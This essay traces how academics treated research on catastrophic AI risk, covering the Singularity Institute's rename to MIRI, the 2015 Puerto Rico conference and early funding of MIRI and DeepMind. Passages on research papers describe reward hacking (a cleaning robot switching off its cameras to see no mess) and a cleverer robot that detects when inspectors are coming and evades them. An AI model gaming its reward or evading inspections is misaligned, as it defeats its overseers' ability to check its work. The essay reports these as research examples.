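Legg gave a similar account to TIME in 2023. When interviewing job candidates, he would often bring up AGI and its risks to see how they reacted, because many people found such ideas "completely bonkers". He had forecast a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. Legg said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent deep learning researchers, both thought he was "pretty crazy" to predict this, though they later changed their minds.

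Legg told these stories after his company had done extremely well, and he could be exaggerating, but he had written much the same thing in his doctoral thesis before the company existed. In the thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) wrote that many people found it difficult to take the idea of superintelligent machines seriously, and that "among researchers the topic is almost taboo: it belongs in science fiction". According to Legg, researchers assured the public that the cleverest computer in the world was perhaps as smart as an ant on a good day.

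Legg lost esteem mainly because he believed that AGI was possible and might come fairly soon. Academics would have rolled their eyes just the same at a researcher who wanted to build AGI and saw no danger in it. His account is therefore only indirect evidence about how they treated warnings of AI risk. It is still relevant, because it is awkward to study the dangers of a machine when your colleagues laugh at the idea that anyone could build one.

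In a 2026 memoir in his newsletter, The Real AI, David Krueger writes that, as far as he knows, he was the second person to enter the field largely because he worried about human extinction. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, which he considered about the best place in the world for deep learning. At first he kept quiet about this worry, partly because he was still learning to program and partly because he was unsure how people would react.

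Over drinks, one of Krueger's labmates asked what everyone thought would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger replied that it would "eat the earth" and that after this it was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he was crazy. He explained that such a machine might want to colonise the reachable universe and would have better uses for the Earth's matter, but he thinks they still considered him nuts. They also seemed surprised that anyone had a view on the question.

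The argument became more serious after Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book got a lot of press, and Krueger says virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation. Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, said people had these worries because they read too much science fiction. He played down the concerns on Radio Canada, then posted the broadcast to the research group's mailing list with an article criticising an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about risks from technology.

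Krueger immediately replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. The discussion ran to 66 replies, including 21 from him and 11 from Bengio. After that, everyone in the group knew what he thought. He recalls that when he began arguing about AI risk with other AI researchers, almost all of them openly mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering.

The same exchange can be read more favourably. Bengio, a famous professor, wrote eleven replies to Krueger, a master's student, on a subject that Bengio thought came out of science fiction. He also argued with Krueger in person, and Krueger most vividly remembers him pointing out that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. The cold-fusion researchers, by contrast, had their paper returned unread. In his first message to the list, which he reproduces, Krueger also wrote that the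 study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". He was trying to win an argument, so he had a reason to make the subject sound respectable, but he evidently did not expect his colleagues to find the claim absurd.

Krueger recalls that researchers were treating him much more politely by about 2016. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on something like computer vision. If he asked whether they were worried too, they said they didn't really think about it. He found this bizarre and compared it to the way people change the subject when talking to a member of a cult. Still, this was much milder than mockery, and a doctoral student could put up with it for years.

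### Jobs, papers and grants

Legg does not seem to have become an outcast after his thesis. The Swiss National Science Foundation had funded his doctorate with two grants. In thanking it, he noted that many funding agencies are unwilling to support such "blue-sky research", so he may have been lucky in his funder. He was also lucky to work with people who shared his interests. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had invented the mathematical model of a superintelligent agent that the thesis was about, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, another committee member, worked on similar ideas.

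Universities employed Shane Legg after he had put "super intelligence" in the title of his thesis and called that title "deliberately provocative" on the first page of the last chapter. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* lists a postdoctoral post in finance at the University of Lugano and a research post at University College London's Gatsby unit, which studies computational neuroscience. While a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, he met Demis Hassabis, and the two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

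But that last chapter was the only place in the thesis where he discussed at length whether anyone would build such machines and whether it was a good idea. Much of the rest came from papers he had already published, on subjects such as how to define intelligence mathematically and what limits apply to any computable agent. The discussion of the future had not been published before. He may have been careful about where he raised the subject, though many theses end with a speculative chapter that nobody would submit to a journal.

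The thesis also won a prize, which TIME calls "notable" without naming the donor. According to an encyclopaedia entry, iiab.live's *Shane Legg*, it was $10,000 from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, but the entry's only source for this is the introduction to an interview on a self-published blog. If that is right, the prize shows very little about what universities thought of him, because it came from the movement whose reputation is in question. Listing it on a job application would not have helped a young academic if the Singularity was as embarrassing as people say.

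Krueger's later career suggests that his views did not block his advancement. His supervisor knew what he thought by the end of the mailing-list argument, and Krueger still went on to a doctorate and later became a professor. He describes a good deal of mockery at Montreal, but no rejected paper or withdrawn offer. His admission to Montreal, which he says surprised him, is weaker evidence. He kept his worries to himself when he first arrived, so it doesn't show how the group would have treated an applicant who had announced them.

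Price had less to fear than either of them. He was moving to Cambridge to become the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy when Tallinn, sharing a taxi with him in Copenhagen, said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price (2013) used this story to introduce his new centre in a *New York Times* article, *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*. He thought Tallinn had been too pessimistic that day, but that there was real cause for concern. Three years after the first conversations about the centre, it won a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. One of the five projects in the application was about the role of reputation in science.

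Newspapers made light of the announcement. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, collected the headlines, including one about a "Terminator centre" opening at Cambridge, and noted that they always came with pictures of red-eyed robot heads. *Robot wars* (2012), a net.wars technology column, welcomed the attention to the subject but noted that everyone had focused on the robots, although the founders' list of threats also included biotechnology and climate change. Rees could tolerate such headlines more easily than a lecturer on a three-year contract could.

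Price took up two unpopular subjects, cold fusion and AI risk, at around the same time and with the same professional standing. An essay he wrote on cold fusion was vetoed, and some people, including friends, disapproved vehemently. His work on AI risk led to a research centre, a grant and some silly headlines. This is only one man's experience, but it suggests that by 2012 AI risk was much less dangerous to a reputation than cold fusion, at least for a professor.

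In 2017 CSER held a workshop at Trinity College on risk and the culture of science. The organisers used the word "mavericks" for some of the invited speakers, who felt that their work had caused them reputational trouble. These speakers came from fields such as nanotechnology risk, geoengineering, cold fusion and AI risk. So at least one person who worked on AI risk still felt the problem strongly enough to give a talk about it, even though the subject had by then been associated with Cambridge for several years.

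Just discussing AI risk seems to have been professionally safe enough. A contributor to the web forum LessWrong emailed researchers questions about the dangers of AI, and *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* includes replies under their own names from the AI researcher John Laird, the statistician Larry Wasserman and the mathematician Sir Timothy Gowers. Krueger recommended a series of this kind to his colleagues in Montreal as a good source of other researchers' opinions. Legg wrote in 2008 that some large conferences had held workshops on human-level AI. One researcher who had helped organise such a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later recalled in *Artificial General Intelligence* that the topic was controversial at the time. But answering emails and holding workshops, like writing commentaries on Chalmers, took little commitment.

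### What the witnesses blame

Legg attributed the taboo to the field's earlier failed promises, not to the Singularity. In the 1960s, AI researchers had some early successes and made bold promises. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would, within twenty years, be able to do any work a man can do. When the machines did not arrive, funding agencies cut the money. A second wave of enthusiasm in the 1980s, for programs called expert systems, ended the same way. Some researchers stopped calling their work artificial intelligence, and people in the field frowned on any talk of building machines with human-level intelligence.

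On this account, the taboo was well established before Vinge's 1993 essay and long before Kurzweil's 2005 book, so Singularity predictions did not start it. They could have prolonged it or made it worse, since Kurzweil was making promises with specific dates, the kind that had embarrassed the field before.

Legg was not an impartial judge of Kurzweil's influence, because he owed his career to Kurzweil and would probably have been slow to notice that Kurzweil's name was putting other people off. He told TIME that he first made his forecast for 2028 while working as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and that he took it seriously enough to go back to university. His thesis cited Kurzweil, along with Moravec, for a rough estimate of the brain's computing capacity, and his examiners passed it.

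Krueger came to the subject by a similar route. When he arrived at Reed College in 2007, he thought of AI as pure science fiction. Almost immediately he met a fan of Kurzweil's, who persuaded him that the creation of AI would be the most important event in human history, and he took every related course he could find. His worry about extinction came later and from other sources. Whatever effect the association with the Singularity had on established academics, Kurzweil's ideas also helped draw some young people into the field, including the two who have described their colleagues' scorn in most detail.

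Science fiction comes up far more often than the Singularity in these accounts. Legg wrote that researchers thought the topic belonged in science fiction, Bengio blamed the science fiction people had read, and newspapers invoked the Terminator. Krueger also remembers that journalists who repeated simplified versions of Bostrom's arguments irritated his colleagues. Price suggested in 2013 that worrying about catastrophe had an image problem, like wearing a seat belt in a taxi, because people are optimists and caution does not seem cool. He later added that scientists who raise such risks may be unwelcome both as doomsayers and for their unconventional views.

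In his 2013 article, Price says he had heard of the "singularity" before he met Tallinn. He attributed the idea to I. J. Good, noted Good's connection with Cambridge and Alan Turing, and showed no embarrassment about it. The net.wars columnist introduced Tallinn as "a serial speaker at the Singularity Summit", so the subject was still associated with the singularity at Cambridge, but the column did not hold this against him. Some academics complained more directly and dismissed the Singularity Institute because of its name, but they were objecting to an organisation, not describing what had happened to a colleague.

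The two labels were not sharply distinct. Vinge wrote science fiction, and the chairs of the AAAI panel had discussed Kurzweil alongside films about robots. A researcher who told a student that a worry came from science fiction might have been thinking of Kurzweil, *The Terminator*, or nothing in particular. The accounts do support the conclusion that the ridicule had several sources and would have existed even without Kurzweil's writing.

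### The people who say nothing

Most of this testimony comes from people who became successful and told their stories after the subject had become respectable, which probably affects what they remember. They are more likely to recall a colleague who rolled their eyes and later asked them for a job than one who listened politely and asked a sensible question. Legg's thesis and Krueger's old email are therefore better evidence than their later recollections. The thesis confirms that the taboo was real in 2008. The email suggests that it was weakening by the time of the mailing-list argument, a slightly more positive picture than the one in the memoir where Krueger reprints it.

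The opposite bias is probably bigger. Accounts like Legg's and Krueger's could make the deterrent look much weaker than it was, because they come from people who weren't deterred. Someone who considered studying AI risk in 2007, imagined telling a supervisor and chose computer vision instead has no reason to publish an account of it. In the invented example, there would be no record of the thirty-eight researchers who never joined in. The three who did would be the ones who minded ridicule least, and they might well say that it was bearable.

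But we would also see no complaints if hardly anyone had wanted to study the subject. Krueger's memoir has some evidence on this point. He went to Montreal expecting to find that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to the day when AI replaced humanity, or had not really thought about the risk. He met a few people who were looking forward to being replaced, but most had not thought about the risk. This suggests that few researchers in the laboratory secretly wanted to study it and were waiting for someone else to start.

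This does not settle the matter, because a taboo may stop people from thinking as well as from speaking. A student who joins a field where nobody talks about human-level machines has little reason to wonder what such machines would do. Still, deep learning had itself been unfashionable until very recently. As an undergraduate in 2009, Krueger attended a short lecture on it that ended with the standard view that neural networks "don't work". The senior people in Montreal had spent years on an approach that most of their profession considered a dead end, and they had put up with the consequences. If they ignored AI risk, fear of embarrassment was probably not the reason.

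## Why did organisations drop the word "Singularity", and did it help?

The Singularity Institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in January 2013. Over the next few years, other people who worried about catastrophic AI risk also stopped using the word. They kept making much the same argument, so their experience gives some idea of how much of academics' reluctance came from the word and how much from the argument.

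### A name that put people off

In June 2012 the institute asked LessWrong readers for ideas, in a post called *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. The post begins with a story about a potential supporter who found the institute's website and wondered whether its mission was worth caring about. He sent an AI researcher the institute's short summary of its case, the 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues, and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, apparently without reading the summary, which did not discuss accelerating change.

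The post blamed the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book. The institute used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, but most people now took it to mean accelerating change. A friend in Britain never used the word when he talked about AI risk, because the people he knew thought Kurzweil's version was "a bit mental". One commenter added that a "prestigious academic type" he knew had dismissed the institute out of hand because of its name.

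The story about the AI researcher is the best evidence in this report that the word itself did damage, because he criticised an argument that the summary didn't make. However, the story reached LessWrong third-hand, and it doesn't name anyone involved. Another commenter suggested that the researcher might have skimmed the summary after all. Its first paragraph describes an AI that would "snowball, creating a cascade of self-improvements", which someone reading in a hurry could easily mistake for accelerating change.

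One commenter asked whether the prestigious academic would have come round if the name had been more attractive and he had read further, but doubted it, because many of the institute's premises seemed even more far-fetched than the singularity. The same question is worth asking of all these stories, since a better name could help with academics who wouldn't otherwise read the argument, but not with those who had read it and disagreed.

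One reader complained that the institute was considering an expensive and risky name change on the basis of "mere anecdote". Others thought the old name was useful because it drew in people interested in Kurzweil's Singularity, some of whom were clever and comfortable with strange ideas. This was a reasonable point, since Legg and Krueger had both come to the subject through Kurzweil.

The angriest critic in the discussion argued that a crankish name is useful to the public because it makes cranks easy to identify. He thought an organisation that responded to losing a donor by changing its name but not its work was trying to deceive people. He added that a "Center for AI Safety", one of the suggested names, should work on things like self-driving cars. Another reader disliked his tone but agreed that replacing a name with a euphemism looks suspicious.

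This argument has some merit, since nobody has time to read every manifesto and a name is some evidence of what is inside. But by relying on the name, the AI researcher refuted the wrong theory, even if he was right to be sceptical of the institute.

### The sale to Singularity University

The post said that the institute would almost certainly not change its name within the next year. The institute changed its name about seven months later because it had sold the old one. Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December 2012 that it had bought the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. Kurzweil was co-founder and chancellor of the university, which taught business people and students about new technology. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, said in the press release that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened"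 since 2000, and that the institute would change its name to prevent confusion between the two organisations.

When MIRI announced its new name in January, it gave the same reason. The confusion was real. One supporter had found that almost every journalist he spoke to mixed up the two organisations, and Joshua Fox wrote in *The Singularity Wars* that he had heard the university's graduates say "I was at Singularity last week", using the word as the university's name.

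But the institute was already discussing its reputation with academics six months before the sale, so confusion with the university cannot be the whole explanation. The announcement also mentions market research on the new name. Researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and had advised it to choose something very general, as university departments do. This is closer to a professional penalty than the stories on LessWrong are, because the name would appear on a researcher's CV. However, the researchers were describing how they might feel, and the announcement does not say how many people the institute asked.

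The sale also shows that the word had commercial value. The institute's staff suspected that the brand was driving academics away, but Singularity University paid for it. The university's customers were executives and entrepreneurs, who evidently found the word attractive.

Fox was pleased with the new name because he thought it got rid of two taboo terms, "Singularity" and "artificial intelligence", both of which had been in the institute's full name. He had worked for a software company where nobody said "artificial intelligence", even in private, although one of the founders had a master's degree in the subject. The institute therefore had a reason to choose "machine intelligence" that was unrelated to Kurzweil's books.

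The institute's staff changed their vocabulary elsewhere too. The Computer History Museum's short biography, *Luke Muehlhauser*, lists his introduction to the subject as *Facing the Singularity*, but the book version is titled *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser, 2013). On his website, Yudkowsky explained that "Singularity" had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" since he helped found the institute, and told readers to forget the word.

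Even people who enjoyed futurism were tiring of the word "Singularity". In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, George Dvorsky and Ramez Naam disagreed about how soon superhuman AI might come but agreed that people should drop the word. Naam, a novelist, pointed out that a mathematical singularity is a point where a value becomes infinite, whereas a machine twice as clever as a person can't suddenly make itself infinitely clever. He also thought the word sounded religious, because people offered the Singularity as the answer to illness, poverty and climate change. Dvorsky expected machine superintelligence and regretted that the word's association with "pseudo-futurism" had made it fashionable to deny the whole idea.

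### The same worry in new words

Bostrom (2014) wrote on the first page of *Superintelligence* that the book was not about exponential growth or "the singularity". Two pages later he explained that people had used the word in too many senses, and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He said he could be clearer without it, and kept Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for the part of the idea he wanted to discuss.

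But Bostrom stayed close to Kurzweil's subject matter in those pages. He began with Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy took 224,000 years to double in size in hunter-gatherer times, 909 years under farming and 6.3 years under industry. Each change made growth roughly 140 to 250 times faster, and another of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks. Bostrom put little weight on this pattern and said that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously did not need "curve-fitting exercises". But anyone flicking through the opening would have seen a graph of world output rising almost vertically, as many people expected from a book about the Singularity.

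The Future of Life Institute was more careful about the setting. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers together in San Juan for four days with economists, lawyers and people who worried about superintelligence. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), there were no journalists, and nobody could share anyone's remarks without permission. The organisers wanted people to speak candidly, and the rules probably also reassured researchers who feared sensational press coverage.

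Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, helped to organise the programme, and panel members Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden attended. They were joined by people who had not been on the panel, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Wendell Wallach, who had noted the absence of machine ethics from the earlier meeting, also attended, as did Bill Hibbard, who had complained about its calming voices.

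The conference devoted a whole afternoon to the intelligence explosion, under the title "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave talks, and the panel included Legg, Yudkowsky and Vinge, who had named the Singularity. The rest of the programme differed from that of a Singularity Summit. It covered jobs, the law and how to build human-level AI, and included nothing about living forever.

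The open letter that accompanied the conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was much milder. It calls for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions "potential pitfalls" but does not use the words "singularity", "superintelligence" or "extinction". It names the AAAI panel as an earlier effort of the same kind.

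The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun (who ran Facebook's AI laboratory), and the presidents of AAAI and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky signed, as did Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University. Yoshua Bengio signed too, although he told Krueger that people had such worries because they read too much science fiction. Even a computer scientist who thought superintelligence was nonsense could agree with the letter that machines should do what people want, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many researchers took catastrophic risk seriously.

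They did make it easier to raise the subject. A student could now point to a letter signed by the most famous people in the field and ask to work on something it recommended. Journalists tended to read the letter as a warning. A Fortune article, Darrow (2015), *Here's your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything*, described Hawking and Musk as signatories of a letter "urging caution".

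### A robot that knocks over vases

In 2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley discussed AI risk with hardly any reference to the far future. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), focused on "accidents", which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It said that public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent agents. It argued that people could discuss accidents productively without these scenarios, and that bringing them up could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

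Their main example is a robot that cleans an office. It might go wrong in five ways:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to get across the room (a negative side effect).
- Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its cameras (reward hacking).
- It should throw away sweet wrappers but not lost phones, and it can't keep asking people which things they want (scalable oversight).
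- It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It learned to clean in offices and does something dangerous in a factory (distributional shift, meaning that the new surroundings differ from those it trained in).

Much of this is the older argument about superintelligence on a smaller scale, with a vase at risk instead of the human race. Amodei and colleagues explained that rewarding a system for only one feature of the world in effect gives it no reason to preserve the others, so it may disrupt them badly for even a tiny advantage in its task. As in the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper, the danger is that the designers left something out of the goal.

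Two of the paper's co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had also been in Puerto Rico, and the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) lists Christiano as one of four participants in a week-long mathematics workshop with Yudkowsky in Berkeley. The paper was written by people who knew the institute's concerns well, and it was partly a translation of those concerns into problems that a machine-learning researcher would recognise.

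"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" may have won people over mainly because it gave them problems they could work on, and not because it spared them embarrassment. When OpenAI announced the paper, it said that many machine-learning researchers had "wondered just how much safety research can be done today". A doctoral student with no superintelligence to experiment on can still build a simulated room with a vase in it and measure how often a program knocks the vase over. A student who ignored Bostrom's book and took up this paper might have been avoiding a disreputable topic, or might have wanted a thesis that could be finished in four years.

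### Readers who still saw the Singularity

Bostrom's disclaimer did not convince a professor of machine learning who reviewed *Superintelligence* in 2016. He complained that the book's story still grew out of the singularity, which he thought had become something like a religion for non-religious people. He understood what he was objecting to, since by "singularity" he meant Good's intelligence explosion, which is a fair description of Bostrom's subject.

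His main objection came from the history of engineering. Craftsmen once cut every screw by hand, and a nut would fit only the bolt it was made for. Later, machines made more accurate parts, which engineers used to build even more accurate machines. But each improvement was harder than the last, and a cutting tool can't shave off a single atom, so anyone in the nineteenth century who predicted that this would soon lead to perfect precision would have been wrong. He expected computers that design computers to meet limits too, even if nobody yet knows where they are. He also complained that Bostrom had never properly defined intelligence, and that the book's technical language made it less credible to experts.

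This is the question of diminishing returns that McDermott had raised with Chalmers, and it would have applied whatever word Bostrom used. But this reviewer at least criticised the right argument, unlike the AI researcher in the LessWrong story. Two people are too few to conclude much from, but this is roughly the improvement Bostrom said he was hoping for when he dropped the word, since he had promised clarity rather than agreement.

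Krueger's colleagues in Montreal had disliked the book too. The Cambridge centre had attracted its "Terminator" headlines without having "Singularity" in its name, so this kind of ridicule clearly did not depend on the word.

Journalists also kept using the word "Singularity". In March 2016 a DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The following month the New York Times published *When Is the Singularity?* (Markoff, 2016), which treated the idea that computers would overtake people within many readers' lifetimes as a misconception.

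Yudkowsky had stopped using the word "Singularity" by the time John Horgan interviewed him again for Scientific American, but Horgan still asked how his vision of the Singularity differed from Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky gave eleven answers. One was that he had dropped the word because it had too many incompatible meanings, and another was that it was false to tell people they were heading for wonderful times by default. Horgan then reminded Yudkowsky of his own description of the Singularity as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy and asked why that was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can predict what machines will do by psychoanalysing the people who talk about them.

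### What the milder language left out

In June 2020 Krueger and Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long list of research that might reduce the chance of human extinction (Critch and Krueger, 2020). They began by saying they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed this danger at length, although their survey of earlier agendas covered *Concrete Problems*, the document attached to the Puerto Rico letter, and a 2014 MIRI agenda with "superintelligence" in its title.

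They offered four possible reasons. Preventing extinction involves so many people, present and future, that it is a hard goal for any single researcher. Computer scientists did not usually write about the harm their work might do. Most of the relevant research also helps with smaller problems and is easier to explain in terms of those. Finally, the idea had first become popular as science fiction, and recent news reports had relied heavily on sensational stories, which was "a deterrent for some academics".

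Only this last reason is about reputation, and it concerns fiction and the press rather than Kurzweil or the Singularity. Critch and Krueger did not say how many academics had been deterred, or give an example. But Krueger had discussed the subject with machine-learning researchers for years, and he still thought the problem worth mentioning five years after Puerto Rico.

They were happy for researchers to explain their work through everyday problems, because this could lead to useful collaborations. But they also saw a danger that a safety method might work on present-day systems and fail on more powerful ones, and that its early success could give people a false sense of security. For example, surprise inspections may stop the cleaning robot from hiding rubbish under the carpet only because it can't tell when an inspector is coming. A cleverer robot might be able to tell, and a researcher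 who had only thought about office robots might not think to check.

Milder language can also hide how many people are worried. Suppose ten of the forty nervous computer scientists in the earlier example start studying "accidents" because they fear extinction, but write only about small accidents such as broken vases. The other thirty can't tell that anyone shares their worry. The new vocabulary makes it safer for each person to start, but somebody eventually has to mention extinction, as Critch and Krueger did, for the others to find out.

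"AI safety" has since become a disputed label too. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. They worried that people now connected the label too closely with human extinction, which could put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons and turn people who don't believe in extinction risk against safety measures in general. The Singularity Institute had a very similar problem in 2012, when one meaning of "Singularity" was driving away people who might have been interested in another.

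The Future of Life Institute, at least, no longer avoids strong language. Its open letters include the *Statement on Superintelligence* from September 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed.

### Too many changes at once

Testing how much the word mattered would be fairly easy. An experimenter could send the same paper to several hundred AI researchers, with "Singularity" in the title of half the copies, and ask whether the work deserved funding. Nobody seems to have done this in 2012, when it would have been most useful. The only alternative is to compare the years before and after the change, but too much else differed between them to isolate the word's effect.

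MIRI alone changed in several ways within a few months. In the newsletter that announced the sale, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had spent twelve years mainly on building a movement and would now spend much more of its money on research. It had already handed its training in rational thinking to a separate organisation. Timelines reports that people credit Muehlhauser with making the institute more professional, and that its relations with AI researchers improved while he was in charge. If academics respected MIRI more in 2014 than in 2011, the change of name might have been the reason, but it might equally have been that MIRI was publishing more mathematics and no longer running a conference with talks about immortality.

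Outside MIRI, the new vocabulary arrived alongside famous supporters such as Hawking, a large gift from Musk, and rapid progress in deep learning, which made powerful AI easier to imagine. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of safety papers had been growing since 2016, the year *Concrete Problems* came out, and suspected that this was partly because companies and researchers were building and using so many deep learning systems.

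Bostrom's institute at Oxford provides a rough comparison, since it never had "Singularity" in its name. If the word had been the main obstacle, AI researchers should have been much more willing to listen to his institute than to the Singularity Institute. The AAAI panel had included nobody from either place. But Bostrom spoke at the Summit and advised the Singularity Institute, so its reputation may have affected his.

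Nate Soares took over from Muehlhauser at the beginning of June 2015. The following week, posting as So8res, he answered questions on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good per unit of money or effort. He said that he planned more "engagement with the academic mainstream" and that he had many opportunities Muehlhauser had not had a year earlier. By June 2014 the institute had already been called MIRI for well over a year. The new name may have helped Soares take advantage of those opportunities, but most of them seem to have come in the year after June 2014, when Bostrom's book was published and the Puerto Rico conference took place.

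## Did the association cost AI risk research money, or bring it in?

The Puerto Rico conference also led to the subject's first very large gift. Before then, it had little funding. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), in 2014 MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford did almost all of the work aimed explicitly at the dangers of superintelligent machines, and together they spent $1.75 million. The division of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that covers AI had a budget of about $185 million that year, according to figures AI Impacts collected.

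The association with Singularity predictions may have put off respectable funders. AI risk research would then have had to rely on donations from enthusiasts, which would have made it look even more like a hobby for outsiders and deterred other funders. But the enthusiasts' money may also have been a pure gain. If no research council would have funded this work in 2005 under any name, there might have been almost no money for it without people who were excited about the Singularity. Both accounts could be true, since the association could have deterred some funders and attracted others.

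### Living on a few donors

The Singularity Institute began accepting donations in 2001 but at first received very little. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of its tax filings, found that it had about $32,000 left at the end of 2004. Donations began to rise steadily in 2006. That winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of other people's gifts, which Timelines treats as the start of his importance to the institute. In 2007 he gave $125,000, and two other donors gave nearly $200,000 between them. The prospective donor had expected many futurism fans giving small amounts, and was surprised that a few rich people supplied most of the money.

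The Summit made little money. Admission was free until 2008, and the 2007 event cost the institute $101,577, nearly a third of what those three donors gave that year. After that, the Summit charged for tickets and found sponsors. By February 2011 it was "(slightly) revenue-positive", according to notes from an interview with the staff by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell (Karnofsky 2011).

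The staff told Karnofsky that the institute had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which was at least a third of the total and perhaps half. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, another researcher, Anna Salamon, earned $36,000, and some junior people got room, board and $1,500 a month. Salamon and a colleague, Carl Shulman, were trying to publish the group's ideas in academic journals, partly to improve its prestige, so some of the Singularity money was funding an attempt to make the subject respectable.

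Karnofsky's view is useful evidence because he advised donors and already accepted the most controversial part of the argument, that an AI with the wrong goals could threaten humanity's existence. He still wasn't willing to endorse the institute, and his reasons had little to do with Kurzweil. He saw no patents, no publications outside philosophy that impressed him, and no sign that this was the right team. He also said that the people who ought to know better mostly seemed to ignore the institute's arguments, and that many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few endorsed the organisation behind it.

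This last point is close to Price's reputation trap. Karnofsky took the lack of respectable supporters as evidence, which is sensible for a non-expert, but it means that a subject that experts avoid will also struggle to raise money. He thought talking to one respectable supporter, Jaan Tallinn, might change his mind. Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone who could refute the institute's ideas, and became a donor when he couldn't find anyone.

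The institute would have had trouble getting public grants under any name. It was a small charity outside the universities, and a research council's reviewers would probably have asked for the same achievements that Karnofsky did. Public money did pay for Shane Legg's doctorate, but he had a university place and a sympathetic supervisor.

### A minute with Peter Thiel

DeepMind is the best example of the association with the Singularity bringing in money. In August 2010, Demis Hassabis gave a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on how neuroscience could help people build AGI. Other talks that year had titles like "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies". According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited so that he could have one minute with Thiel, who funded the conference.

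Hassabis used the minute to talk to Thiel about chess. He later told the New York Times, in an interview that Business Insider summarised, that he knew Thiel loved the game and had prepared a remark about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day, and later supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million that DeepMind raised.

People from the Singularity movement also introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. According to a book review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with connecting them and with influencing Thiel's early investments in AI. Tallinn played a smaller part than some accounts imply. Correcting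 one of them, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his fund had joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Thiel seems to have been drawn to DeepMind partly because most researchers didn't take AGI seriously. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because it was contrarian, and by late 2012 he had stopped because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream.

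Some of the benefit eventually reached research on risk. AI Impacts estimated that by the end of 2016 DeepMind probably had the world's second-largest technical safety group, after MIRI. But the group had only the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had just arrived. AI Impacts assumed that companies spent $300,000 a year per researcher, which would put the group's cost at about $1 million a year, compared with the £200 million DeepMind spent on staff in 2017.

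Most of what Thiel helped to start was an effort to build AGI, and he seems to have wanted it soon. He told the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. He also funded warnings about AI. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1,627,000 from his foundation, which is less than the roughly $2.25 million he put into DeepMind. Neither investment would have given much help to a lecturer who wanted to write about the dangers of AI in 2010.

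### Promises of paradise

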